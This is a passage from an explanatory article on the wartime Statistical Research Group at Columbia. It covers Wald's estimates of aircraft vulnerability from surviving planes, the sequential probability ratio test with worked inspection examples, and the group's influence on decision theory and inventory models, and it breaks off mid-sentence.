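# The wartime Statistical Research Group at Columbia and Mirowski's history of "cyborg" economics

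## What was the Statistical Research Group, and what did it do for the armed services?

The Statistical Research Group (SRG) was a team of statisticians, mathematicians and economists at Columbia University that worked on problems for the US armed services from 1942 to 1945. Its best-known product is sequential analysis, a set of statistical methods in which the data collected so far determine whether to take another observation. Several members, among them Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Leonard Savage, became leading figures in postwar economics and statistics. In *Machine Dreams* (2002), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski placed the group among the wartime origins of what he calls a "cyborg science", a field that formed around the computer and military research and blurs the line between humans and machines.

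### Origins, staff and working methods

Much of the SRG's work was operations research or bordered on it. Operations research is the quantitative study of how an organisation, at first a military one, carries out its tasks, so as to inform its decisions. The US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, under the physicist Philip Morse, was a pure example. According to HistoryNet, Morse's group moved to Washington in June 1942 and joined the staff of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the fleet. The contents list of the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report 1 DEC 45* (1945) includes searching for submarines, screening convoys, countering the German acoustic torpedo, and visits to bases in London and the Pacific. The SRG, by contrast, worked from offices in upper Manhattan, several administrative steps away from any fighting unit.

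From late 1942, the Applied Mathematics Panel (AMP) gave contracts to university groups such as the SRG. The panel was under the National Defense Research Committee, which was in turn under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian organisation. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who in peacetime ran the Rockefeller Foundation's funding for the natural sciences, headed the panel. The SRG's memorandum 85, on damage to aircraft, reflects this arrangement, as it is also the AMP's memorandum 76.1.

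The SRG is slightly older than the panel that oversaw it. The historian William Thomas, in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, dates its beginning to the summer of 1942, when Weaver still headed a section for fire control, the engineering of aiming and timing gunfire. Weaver asked Harold Hotelling, a statistician and economist at Columbia, to help recruit a team. Hotelling sent him to two former students, W. Allen Wallis of Stanford and Jacob Wolfowitz, who was then teaching in New York's public schools, and they became the core of the group. A book chapter, *The Statistical Research Group of World War II*, instead has a telegram reaching Wallis in the spring, so the exact sequence is a little uncertain.

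Wallis had already volunteered. Earlier in 1942 he wrote to the government on behalf of the Stanford statisticians, and W. Edwards Deming of the Census Bureau replied with four single-spaced pages proposing short courses on quality control for engineers. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes this account and much else from Wallis's 1980 memoir of the SRG, which remains the main source on the group's daily life.

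Wallis became director of research. The group had 18 researchers in all, including Hotelling, Wolfowitz, Savage, Stigler, Friedman (from 1943) and the mathematician Abraham Wald, and Norbert Wiener was a consultant for a time. The group recruited through personal acquaintance. About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates of Hunter or Vassar, did the arithmetic, and when they had less to do they computed statistical tables that the group later published. The arithmetic was slow. One SRG memorandum uses a procedure from a leaflet for Marchant desk calculators to find the root of a single fifth-degree equation, and it takes four rounds of approximation.

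The armed services brought the group its problems, and there were hundreds of them. *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo, 2008) notes that the problems the group's economists worked on came from the services. Wallis recalled studies of how to mix the ammunition in aircraft machine guns, how to inspect rocket fuel, and where to set proximity fuzes so that shells burst above ground troops. The group also calculated pursuit curves for aiming missiles and torpedoes, and analysed data on range finders, stored food, high-temperature alloys, mustard gas and clothing.

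In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman tentatively interprets Wallis's memoir to mean that the SRG answered the questions it received and hardly ever advised on applications. The work was still practical. In February 1944 the mathematician Edwin Paxson, then consulting at Eglin Field in Florida, complained to Weaver that the AMP was doing nothing about a certain gunsight. Paxson argued that operational research groups in the theatres of war could handle urgent tactical questions and the National Defense Research Committee could handle long-range development, but that between these lay "stop-gap problems" for which an imperfect method was much better than none. Weaver answered that the panel had been preaching the same philosophy for a year or more, and he hired Paxson within months.

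### Eight machine guns or four cannon

Weaver had wanted a team because of a British theory that American officers found unreadable. The theory came from L. B. C. Cunningham, an instructor in ballistics at an Air Ministry armament school. Ordinary weapons trials measured how fast a gun fired, how accurately, and what damage a round did to a passive target. These figures often fail to settle which gun to choose, since a gun that fires faster may do less damage with each hit. In a paper of November 1937, Cunningham instead modelled two opponents shooting at each other at the same time. He used the weapons' specifications, probabilistic assumptions about the damage from hits, and a stated tactic of approach or withdrawal to estimate the outcome of the fight. This gave designers a common measure for comparing guns that differed in other respects.

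Cunningham became head of the British Air Warfare Analysis Section in 1940, and the section's first two reports set out the theory. Weaver showed them to so many American officers that, "in self defense" as he put it, they suggested he have someone summarize them in less mathematical language. According to Thomas, this was Wallis and Wolfowitz's first task.

The group's first new application was to decide whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre machine guns or four 20 mm cannon. The group began by listing what it needed to know: the nature of the combat, the armament of both planes, the accuracy of the guns and how much it varied, the ammunition, and the vulnerability of the planes. Experienced officers discussed the list with them at length. For many items nobody knew the true value, but everyone could agree on a range that almost certainly contained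 it. The mathematicians then worked through the duel with different values to see which uncertainties affected the choice of guns.

The comparison between the machine guns and the cannon depended on vulnerability, about which the group tried five assumptions. The machine guns did better under four of them, and under the fifth the cannon had a 20 per cent advantage in securing a favourable outcome.

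Machine guns came out ahead under four of the five assumptions, but this did not settle the choice, because the assumptions were guesses spread over a range and nothing made them equally probable. If the fifth was true, the other four were irrelevant. Weaver therefore called the study "necessarily inconclusive". He still thought it valuable, because it identified the information needed for a conclusive answer and supplied the method for using it. Even a large uncertainty justifies further research, such as test flights, only if it could reverse the ranking of two options. This matters when, as an SRG report on the theory pointed out, planes, pilots, scientists and time for experiments are all scarce.

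Thomas concludes from this case that these mathematicians generally used their models to expose the assumptions on which people were already deciding. They did not think the models represented combat accurately or could settle a decision by themselves. The gun study fits this reading well, although the main source is Weaver's own report of January 1946, and Weaver was an enthusiast. The services did not always share his enthusiasm. When the AMP later studied tactics for the B-29 bomber, the leaders of the Army Air Forces took an interest in the flight tests and eventually in experiments with models. By Weaver's account, they had no interest in the analytical studies at Princeton that were supposed to tie the results together.

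### The planes that did not come back

The gun comparison depended on the probability that a hit brings a plane down. Abraham Wald tried to estimate that probability from combat records. Wald came from Cluj in Transylvania and had worked in Vienna until he lost his academic position there because he was Jewish. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he was studying statistics under Hotelling at Columbia by September 1938 and was on the faculty from 1941.

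Ground crews can count the holes only in planes that return. For the rest, they know only how many are missing. A record of survivors misleads whenever survival depends on the thing being studied, an error now known as survivorship bias. Wald's eight memoranda on the problem, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, show how much one can still infer from the planes that returned.

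His first example has 400 planes, of which 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Enemy hits cause every loss, so a plane without a hit comes home.
- The numbers are large enough that chance fluctuations do not matter.
- No plane took more hits than the worst-damaged survivor, here five. (Wald proves this from milder premises: if the number of hits has some ceiling and no hit is certain to be fatal, then in a very large force some plane with the maximum number gets back.)
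- The chance of surviving a hit does not depend on how many hits the plane has already survived. Only the last step requires this.

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a plane survives its $i$-th hit, given that it survived the earlier ones. Let $A_i$ be the number of planes that return with exactly $i$ hits, and $N_i$ the number that take at least $i$ hits, whether they return or not. The following derivation is Casselman's. Of the $N_i$ planes that take an $i$-th hit, $q_iN_i$ survive it, and each of those either goes home with exactly $i$ hits or takes another one:

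$$q_iN_i = A_i + N_{i+1}.$$

No plane takes a sixth hit, so $N_5 = A_5/q_5$. Putting this into the equation for $N_4$, the result into the equation for $N_3$, and so on down to $N_1$, gives

$$N_1 = \frac{A_1}{q_1} + \frac{A_2}{q_1q_2} + \dots + \frac{A_5}{q_1q_2q_3q_4q_5}.$$

The left side is no mystery, since every plane except the 320 without a hit took at least one: $N_1 = 400 - 320 = 80$. With $a_i$ for the proportion $A_i/N$ of all $N$ planes, and $n$ for the largest number of hits on a survivor, this is Wald's basic equation:

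$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{a_j}{q_1q_2\cdots q_j} = 1 - a_0.$$

Wald also derives the same result in a shorter way. If the enemy had fired dummy bullets, some proportion $b_j$ of the planes would have taken exactly $j$ hits. With real bullets, only a fraction $q_1q_2\cdots q_j$ of those planes would have survived, so $b_j = a_j/(q_1\cdots q_j)$. The $b_j$ for one or more hits must add up to $1-a_0$.

This is one equation with five unknowns. The fourth assumption makes all the $q_i$ equal, which leaves

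$$\frac{32}{q} + \frac{20}{q^2} + \frac{4}{q^3} + \frac{2}{q^4} + \frac{2}{q^5} = 80.$$

If hits were harmless, $q$ would be 1 and the left side would be 60, the number of planes that came back with damage. That is 20 short of 80, and the difference is the number of missing planes. As $q$ falls, every term grows, and the sum reaches 80 at $q \approx 0.851$. Each hit therefore has about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the plane down.

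We can now calculate how many of the 20 lost planes went down on their first hit, their second, and so on. Eighty planes took a first hit, which brought down 14.9 per cent of them, or about 12. Of the 68 that remained, 32 went home, so about 36 took a second hit, and the count continues in the same way. The results include fractions because they are expected numbers.

| Hit | Planes that took it | Fell to it | Went home after it |
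|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.0 | 11.9 | 32 |
| Second | 36.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Third | 10.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

The first hit accounts for most of the losses only because far more planes took a first hit than a second. In another example from the same memorandum, a fifth of the planes are lost instead of a twentieth, yet $q$ is 0.87, almost the same as before. The enemy hits more planes in that example, but a plane is about as likely to survive a hit, which is what $q$ measures.

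These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that $q$ is constant, and Wald examined what happens without it. If we know only that each further hit is at least as dangerous as the one before, the data give lower bounds on the chance of surviving. For two hits the bound is 0.72, practically the same as the estimate under constant $q$. For five hits it is 0.09, against an estimate of 0.45. The simple calculation is therefore reliable for lightly damaged planes but close to guesswork for heavily damaged ones. Chance fluctuations also make $q$ itself uncertain. For an invented mission of 500 planes with much the same pattern of damage, Wald's 95 per cent confidence limits for $q$ are 0.80 and 0.91, so the risk per hit could be anything from 9 to 20 per cent.

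### Which parts need armour?

In the fifth memorandum, Wald considered how vulnerable each part of the plane was. Damage to returning planes is not enough to determine this. If a plane has two areas and every hole in the survivors is in the first, then every hit on the second may have been fatal, or the enemy may never have hit it. Telling these cases apart requires outside information on how hits are distributed over a plane. Wald proposed to get it from the dispersion of the guns, from test firing with dummy bullets or, in his worked example, from the area that each part exposes to attack.

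The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is then that part's share of the holes in surviving planes, divided by its share of all hits and multiplied by the overall $q$. In Wald's example, the engines make up 27 per cent of the exposed area but have only 19 per cent of the holes. With an overall $q$ of 0.85, the chance of surviving a hit on the engines is $(0.193/0.269)\times 0.85 = 0.61$. For the fuselage, which has 35 per cent of the area and 39 per cent of the holes, the chance is 0.95. The returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, but a hit on the engines is about eight times as likely to be fatal.

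A very popular story is based on this reasoning. Air force officers plan to armour the fuselage, where they see the most holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines, where they see none, and they take his advice. War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald's Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* is one of many retellings. Outlook India adds that the Royal Air Force placed its armour as Wald advised and that losses declined. It also reports Wald's calculation that the deadliest single hit was a cannon shell in the engine, followed by a hit on the cockpit. That calculation is in Wald's last memorandum, but he made up the data to illustrate his method, so the figure of 0.534 for a 20 mm shell in the engine doesn't describe real aircraft.

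Casselman looked for evidence behind the story and found only the memoranda themselves and a few remarks by Wallis. Wallis's 1980 memoir mentions aircraft vulnerability twice without naming Wald. But in a rejoinder in the same journal issue, Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald, assuming on good evidence that hits fell uniformly, saw why this was wrong and devised his methods. Casselman missed this passage until the statistician Stephen Stigler, George's son, pointed it out. He then added a postscript conceding that his indignation at the internet had been overblown.

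A witness supports the core of the story, though in an account written more than 35 years later. No witness or known document supports the dramatic details of a confrontation with officers, an order to armour the engines, or a fall in losses as a result. Wallis's memoir lists a wartime note he wrote, *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which might contain more information, but Casselman did not know whether a copy survives.

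Wald ends the last of his memoranda by saying that such conclusions can guide the placing of protective armour and the prediction of losses on a future mission. He does not go as far as telling the air force to move its armour, but Casselman is too strict in writing that the memoranda contain nothing about what the military should do.

The memoranda nearly disappeared. Around 1980 Wallis brought a box of old SRG papers to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who read them all, judged most not worth preserving and kept only those by Wald. In his July 1980 covering note to the reprint of Wald, DePoy wrote that some copies had been available before then and that analysts had applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

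## How did sequential analysis arise, and how does it work?

### Testing with a fixed sample

Suppose the Navy wants to know which of two projectile designs, A and B, is better. It fires them in pairs and notes which does better in each pair. Milton Friedman used this example in his 1998 memoirs, which QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes at length. The standard procedure was to fix the number of pairs in advance, say at 1,000. The Navy could regard A as superior if it won more than 53 per cent of them, and B as superior if A won less than 47 per cent. Any result in between left the question open.

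Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. If the designs are equally good, one of them will still win more than 53 per cent of pairs by chance in about 5 per cent of such tests. Rejecting a true hypothesis, here that the designs are equal, is called a type I error, and its probability is written α. If A is better and would win 55 per cent of pairs in the long run, the test will fail to detect this about 11 per cent of the time. Failing to reject a false hypothesis is called a type II error, and its probability is written β. Moving the cut-off makes one error less likely but the other more likely, so the Navy has to fire more rounds to reduce both.

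### The captain's complaint

Captain Garret L. Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance thought that such tests wasted ammunition. He told Wallis that a seasoned ordnance officer who was present might see after a few thousand or even a few hundred rounds that a new method was obviously worse, or obviously better than anyone had hoped. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), Schuyler wanted a rule, specified in advance, for ending an experiment early.

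Factory inspectors had the same problem. Suppose an inspector must test 1,000 shells from a lot of 50,000 and reject the lot if five fail. If the fifth failure comes at the 400th shell, the inspector can stop, since the other 600 tests cannot change the result. Thomas, who draws on the historian Judy Klein in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, describes inspectors who also stopped when failures were piling up but had not reached the limit, or when hardly any had appeared. The Navy asked the SRG whether this was legitimate.

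Stopping a test early is unreliable if done carelessly. If the Navy applied the 53 per cent rule after every pair, the first pair would always end the test, because one design would then have won 100 per cent of the firings. Each extra look at the data adds another chance of reaching a false verdict by luck.

Wallis and Friedman noticed that even the best possible test for exactly $N$ firings improves if the tester may stop once the result is certain. A test that is somewhat worse at $N$ firings might therefore be the better choice if it has a good chance of ending much earlier. They worked out some of the trade-offs between sample size and power, which is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis, but could not show that such a test would beat the existing ones. QuantEcon also credits Hotelling with important contributions to formulating the problem.

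In a 1950 letter quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Wallis described what happened next. Walking down Morningside Drive from the office, he and Friedman discussed whether to hand the idea to a better mathematician. Friedman thought it might be bigger than anything either of them would hit on again. They gave it away knowing that they could not count on any credit. They had to get permission to approach Wald, whose time was "too valuable to be wasted". Wald was noncommittal at first. The next day he phoned to say that the idea made sense but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than the existing ones. On the second day he phoned again to say that the tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. This was in April 1943.

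Wallis's and Friedman's recollections agree about Schuyler, but they are not independent evidence, because Friedman took the captain's words from Wallis. They seem to differ on why the two economists gave up on the problem. According to QuantEcon's summary, which is based on Friedman's memoirs, they realised they could not solve it. Wallis remembered that Friedman was "pretty confident" they could, and that he himself had doubts. Wallis was writing only seven years later, so his version probably deserves more weight, and "stumped" is a little strong as a description of Friedman.

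The accounts also differ about what Schuyler was testing. Friedman says it was two designs of projectile, while Wojton and colleagues say it was the chance of hitting a dive bomber that flies straight at the gun. Perhaps both subjects came up in the same conversations. Conversable Economist mistakenly calls Schuyler a general, but he was a Navy captain.

### The sequential probability ratio test

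Wald's solution was the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It decides between two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$, each of which gives a definite probability to every possible observation. Let these probabilities be $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ for an observation $x$. If the observations are independent, the likelihood ratio after $n$ of them is a product:

$$\Lambda_n = \frac{p_1(x_1)}{p_0(x_1)}\times\frac{p_1(x_2)}{p_0(x_2)}\times\dots\times\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}.$$

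It starts at 1, rises with each observation that is more probable under $H_1$, and falls with each that is more probable under $H_0$. The tester chooses an upper limit $A$ and a lower limit $B$ and, after every observation, does one of three things:

- if $\Lambda_n \ge A$, stop and reject $H_0$;
- if $\Lambda_n \le B$, stop and accept $H_0$;
- otherwise, take another observation.

To see how the limits control the errors, consider all the sequences of observations that end at the upper limit. Each is at least $A$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, because its likelihood ratio is at least $A$. The same must then hold for their total probability. Under $H_0$ this total is the true probability of a type I error, $\alpha'$. Under $H_1$ it is $1-\beta'$, where $\beta'$ is the true probability of a type II error. (This relies on Wald's proof that the test is certain to end eventually.)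 The same argument for the lower limit gives a second inequality:

$$1-\beta' \ge A\alpha', \qquad \beta' \le B(1-\alpha').$$

If the ratio always landed exactly on a limit, both would be equalities. Solving them for the desired error probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives Wald's limits:

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The limits depend only on the two error probabilities, so they are the same for shells, fuzes or rocket fuel. The tester never has to work out how the sample size will vary.

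The last observation usually carries the ratio past the limit, which statisticians call overshoot, so the limits are only approximate. With Wald's values for $A$ and $B$, the inequalities guarantee that $\alpha' \le \alpha/(1-\beta)$ and $\beta' \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$. Multiplying these out and adding them gives $\alpha'+\beta' \le \alpha+\beta$, so at most one of the errors can exceed its target. Fischer and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that this is not good enough for a trial that must keep $\alpha$ below a prescribed level. Setting the limits at $1/\alpha$ and $\beta$ instead guarantees that neither error exceeds its target, but makes the test slightly longer.

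### An inspection, item by item

Suppose a lot is good if 5 per cent of its items are defective and bad if 20 per cent are. The inspector accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good lot (α = 0.05) and a 10 per cent risk of accepting a bad one (β = 0.10). The limits are then $A = 0.90/0.05 = 18$ and $B = 0.10/0.95 \approx 0.105$.

A defective item is four times as likely in a bad lot as in a good one, so it multiplies the ratio by $0.20/0.05 = 4$. A sound item multiplies it by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.842$. Two defectives in a row bring the ratio to 16, just short of the limit, and a third brings it to 64, so the inspector rejects the lot. Thirteen sound items in a row leave the ratio at 0.107, and a fourteenth lowers it below 0.105, so the inspector accepts the lot.

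When sound and defective items come mixed, one defective cancels about eight sound items. The inspector does not have to multiply anything on the factory floor, as a table prepared in advance is enough:

| Defectives so far | Accept when the sample reaches | Reject if the latest defective came no later than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 items | – |
| 1 | 23 items | – |
| 2 | 32 items | – |
| 3 | 41 items | item 10 |
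| 4 | 50 items | item 19 |
| 5 | 59 items | item 28 |

On a chart of defectives against items inspected, the two limits are parallel straight lines, and the inspector plots the running count of defectives until it crosses one of them. The slope of the lines here is 0.11, between the two defect rates.

The average length of the test follows from another of Wald's results. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, gives it as Wald's equation: the expected total of a sum that stops at a random point is the expected number of terms times the mean of one term. Taking logarithms turns the likelihood ratio into such a sum. Each defective adds 1.386 and each sound item subtracts 0.172, so in a good lot the mean step is

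$$0.05\times 1.386 - 0.95\times 0.172 \approx -0.094.$$

If we ignore overshoot, the sum ends at $\ln B = -2.251$ in 95 per cent of good lots and at $\ln A = 2.890$ in the other 5 per cent, so its average final value is $-1.994$. The expected sample is therefore $1.994/0.094$, or about 21 items. The same calculation for a bad lot gives 17. A fixed-sample test with the same two risks needs about 34 items by the usual normal approximation.

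These figures make the sequential test look slightly better than it is, because a jump by a factor of four overshoots badly. Following every possible path through the table gives true errors of about 3 and 9 per cent, both smaller than the inspector asked for, and average samples of about 24 and 21 items. The normal approximation also makes the fixed test look better than it is. The smallest fixed sample that keeps both risks within their targets is 38 items, with rejection at five defectives. The sequential test therefore still reduces the average sample by between a third and a half.

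Schuyler's projectiles are an even simpler case. Suppose the hypotheses are that A wins 53 per cent of pairs and that A wins 47 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of each error. (This leaves out the verdict that neither is better.) Each win for A multiplies the ratio by 53/47 and each loss divides it by 53/47, so a win and a loss cancel and only the lead matters. The Navy stops when one design is 25 wins ahead. If A's true rate is 53 per cent, this takes about 380 pairs on average, against roughly 750 for a fixed test. If A's true rate is 70 per cent, it takes about 63. The rule stops a test early, as the captain expected a seasoned officer to do, but with known risks of error.

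### How good is the test?

Wald conjectured that no test could do better, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Their result covers any SPRT for two hypotheses that each fix the probabilities completely. No other test, sequential or not, with error probabilities as small as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether $H_0$ or $H_1$ is true. It is unusual for one test to be best in both cases, since accepting good lots faster might be expected to make rejecting bad ones slower.

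The theorem concerns only the average test length under the two stated hypotheses, but real lots don't have defect rates of exactly 5 or 20 per cent. Tests tend to be longest, on average, between these rates, at a defect rate near the slope of the lines, where the path runs parallel to both limits. In the inspection example, this maximum average is about 27 items by Wald's approximation. Armitage, in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, calls it remarkable that in many practical cases even this maximum is below the fixed sample size.

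The theorem also does not limit how long a single test may last. In the inspection example, about one good lot in seven needs more than the 38 items of the fixed plan. Wald suggested stopping the test after some large number of observations and taking whichever decision then looks better. This changes the error probabilities unless the cut-off is very high. Later statisticians, including Armitage, designed tests with a maximum length. These are only slightly less efficient than Wald's test when one of the two hypotheses is true, and more efficient when the truth lies between them.

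An SPRT is optimal for its actual error probabilities. Wald's approximate limits do not give exactly the α and β that the tester chose, so another test that meets those targets may need fewer observations.

The difficulty with sequential analysis is often that results arrive too slowly to influence the next observation. Armitage gives the example of a social policy whose effect takes five years to show, where stopping early would make little sense.

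### Secrecy, forerunners and use

The SRG reported Wald's theory to the National Defense Research Committee in a restricted document of 1943. Wald later explained that the committee wanted to keep the method from the enemy for a time because it saved so many observations and was so simple to apply. The secrecy was incomplete. According to Lai, one of Wald's main mathematical tools was not restricted, and Wald published it in 1944. Wald also taught the contents of the classified report in a course whose only student was Harold Freeman, whose biography of Wald is on MacTutor. Freeman wrote that the contents remained classified until after the war, but a journal published Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in June 1945, while the war against Japan was still going on.

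The idea of letting early results decide how much to inspect predates Wald. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig proposed double sampling for factory inspection. The inspector takes a small first sample, which is enough to recognise a very good or very bad batch, and takes a second only if the first is inconclusive. In 1943 Walter Bartky of Chicago extended this to many stages, and his procedure was very close to a special case of Wald's. Wald acknowledged Dodge and Romig, as well as the large surveys that P. C. Mahalanobis had designed in successive stages. Wald's own contribution was the ratio test and a general theory of its errors and the average number of observations it needs.

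George Barnard did related work in Britain during the war and published it in 1946. Wald started from the required error probabilities and derived a sampling plan, whereas Barnard started from a given plan and worked out its properties. Barnard noticed that an inspection plan resembles a game of chance. The inspector's score moves up and down like a gambler's money until it reaches a target or runs out, and some seventeenth- and eighteenth-century solutions to gambling problems apply directly.

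Barnard also interpreted the likelihood ratio differently from Wald, who used it to decide when to stop. *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (Vovk, 2023) recounts that in 1947 Barnard treated its value at any moment as the strength of the evidence so far. If the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the probability of $H_0$ after the data is $1/(\Lambda+1)$, which is 1 in 19 at the inspector's upper limit of 18.

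There is less evidence that industry adopted the method widely than its fame would suggest. The decision to restrict it is evidence of what officials expected from it, but doesn't show how many factories used it. The SRG published an elementary manual with worked applications in 1945, so it was trying to reach practical users. Two decades later, Armitage judged that theory had perhaps moved ahead of practice.

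Sequential analysis began in the armed services, but Wojton and colleagues, writing for the Pentagon's testing office, found it underused in recent defence testing, although a military handbook includes an SPRT for checking how long equipment runs between failures. Testers often have to set the number of runs and the resources in a formal plan long before the first result, and scoring one trial may take longer than the interval before the next. By contrast, sequential designs are common in clinical trials.

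Fischer and Ramdas have recently found a way to reduce some of the waste caused by overshoot. They mainly consider a version of the SPRT that can stop only to reject $H_0$, with $1/\alpha$ as its limit. If $H_0$ is true, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, since each new factor is 1 on average. (In the inspection example, $0.05\times 4 + 0.95\times 0.842 = 1$.) A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which is why a limit of 20 keeps α within 5 per cent. Because the test ends at 20, Fischer and Ramdas cut off any winnings beyond that, which makes the game slightly unfavourable, and then enlarge each factor just enough to make it fair again. The ratio reaches the limit sooner and the guarantee still holds. In simulations with normally distributed data, this saved between 3.4 and 11.8 per cent of the observations,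 with the largest saving where the two hypotheses were furthest apart.

They also applied the technique to election audits, in which officials draw ballots one at a time until they have enough evidence that the declared winner really won. The gain there was small because a single ballot changes the evidence so little that there is hardly any overshoot to recover.

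## What did members of the group carry into decision theory and economics?

### Wald's decision functions

Abraham Wald treated statistics as a choice between actions before the SRG existed, and the statistician Jerzy Neyman had already described a test as a rule of behaviour in the 1930s. According to Teira, in *Milton Friedman, the Statistical Methodologist*, Neyman's confidence level is how often someone who always follows the rule will be right, not the probability that any single conclusion is true. Wald's 1939 paper on estimation and testing also considered how serious each mistake would be.

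In this theory the statistician must choose an action, such as accepting a lot of shells, without knowing the true state of affairs $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta,a)$ is what action $a$ costs if $\theta$ is true. A decision function $\delta$ assigns an action to each possible set of data $X$. Since the data are random, Wald judged a decision function by its expected loss in each state, which he called its risk:

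$$R(\theta,\delta)=E_\theta\big[L(\theta,\delta(X))\big].$$

The minimax rule is the decision function with the smallest maximum risk over all the states. A Bayesian instead assigns each state a probability and minimises the average risk.

Take the same lots as in the inspection example, with 5 per cent of items defective in a good lot and 20 per cent in a bad one. Suppose that rejecting a good lot costs \$10,000, accepting a bad one costs \$20,000, and a correct decision costs nothing. The inspector tests ten items and has five possible rules:

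| Rule | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad | Average risk if one lot in five is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every lot | \$0 | \$20,000 | \$4,000 |
| Reject at three defectives | \$120 | \$13,560 | \$2,800 |
| Reject at two defectives | \$860 | \$7,520 | \$2,190 |
| Reject at one defective | \$4,010 | \$2,150 | \$3,640 |
| Reject every lot | \$10,000 | \$0 | \$8,000 |

The minimax rule among these five is to reject at one defective, because its worst case, \$4,010, is the lowest. But an inspector who knows that one lot in five is bad should wait for a second defective before rejecting the lot, which cuts the average risk by about 40 per cent.

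The inspector can lower the worst-case risk further by choosing between rules at random. Rejecting at one defective 78 per cent of the time, and at two defectives otherwise, has a risk of about \$3,320 whether the lot is good or bad. In 1928 John von Neumann had proved that, in any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the smallest loss one player can guarantee by randomising equals the largest gain the other can enforce. In a 1945 paper, Wald treated statistical decisions as a game of this kind, in which the statistician chooses a decision function, an opponent called Nature chooses the state, and the risk is the statistician's loss. In the example, Nature's best strategy is to make 37 per cent of lots bad. The two rules in the mixture then both have an average risk of \$3,320, and no other rule in the table has a lower one.

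In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald conceded that nature does not actually try to maximize an inspector's losses. He thought it perhaps reasonable to act as if it did, since the statistician doesn't know nature's choice. But if only one lot in five is bad, the cautious mixture costs about \$1,100 more per lot than rejecting at two defectives.

The SRG's contribution to this theory was the option to continue sampling. In 1939 Wald treated the sample size as fixed in advance. After his wartime work on the SPRT, he let the decision function also determine whether to take another observation, and he included the cost of observations in the risk. He also proved that, under broad conditions, for any decision function there is a Bayesian one, or a limit of Bayesian ones, that does at least as well in every state. Wald used prior probabilities mainly as a mathematical device, but later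 Bayesians attached great importance to this result.

### Stop now or look again?

Once observations have a price, the value of the next one depends on what the inspector would do after seeing it, which may be to take yet another. Suppose each test costs \$100, and let $p$ be the current probability that the lot is bad. If $V(p)$ is the smallest expected cost from this point on, then

$$V(p)=\min\big\{20{,}000\,p,\;\;10{,}000\,(1-p),\;\;100+E[V(p')]\big\}.$$

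The three terms are the costs of accepting, of rejecting, and of testing another item, and $p'$ is the probability after that test. Since $V$ appears on both sides, the equation is recursive. One way to solve it is to work backwards, first for an inspector who may test no more items, then for an inspector who may test one more, then two.

At $p=1/3$, accepting and rejecting both have an expected cost of \$6,667. The next item has a one in ten chance of being defective. A defective item would raise $p$ to 2/3, and rejecting would then have an expected cost of \$3,333. A sound item would lower $p$ to about 0.30, and accepting would then have an expected cost of \$5,926. Weighted by their probabilities, these costs average \$5,667, so the test saves an average of \$1,000 and costs \$100. If the inspector may also test a second item, the expected total, including the tests, falls from \$5,767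 to \$5,107.

If the number of tests is unlimited, the best plan is to keep testing while $p$ lies between two fixed values. The data affect $p$ only through the likelihood ratio, so fixed limits on $p$ are also fixed limits on the ratio, and the plan is an SPRT. Wald and Wolfowitz used an artificial problem of this kind to prove that the test is optimal.

Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick then made the recursion the centre of the theory. They did this work in the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank, and published it in 1949. Girshick had been a member of the SRG. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, writes that they formalised the SRG's method within decision theory. She regards a later inventory study that Arrow also worked on as the link between Wald's method and a general theory of decisions made in stages.

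### Spare parts and reservoirs

Two summers later the Office of Naval Research brought Arrow and the economist Jacob Marschak to RAND to study inventories. The Navy had a strong interest in the subject. By one 1953 estimate, it kept records on more than three million different items.

They and the mathematician Theodore Harris analysed the two-bin policy, a rule that businesses already used. When the stock falls to $s$ or lower, the manager orders enough to bring it up to $S$. General Arnold had described something similar to aircraft manufacturers in 1939, when he asked for 3,000 planes for operations and 2,000 in reserve to cover the delay before new production arrived. Klein reads this as a policy with $S$ = 5,000 and $s$ = 2,000.

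Arrow, Harris and Marschak let demand vary at random. If $L(y)$ is the expected cost, now and in all later periods, of starting with a stock $y$ above $s$, then

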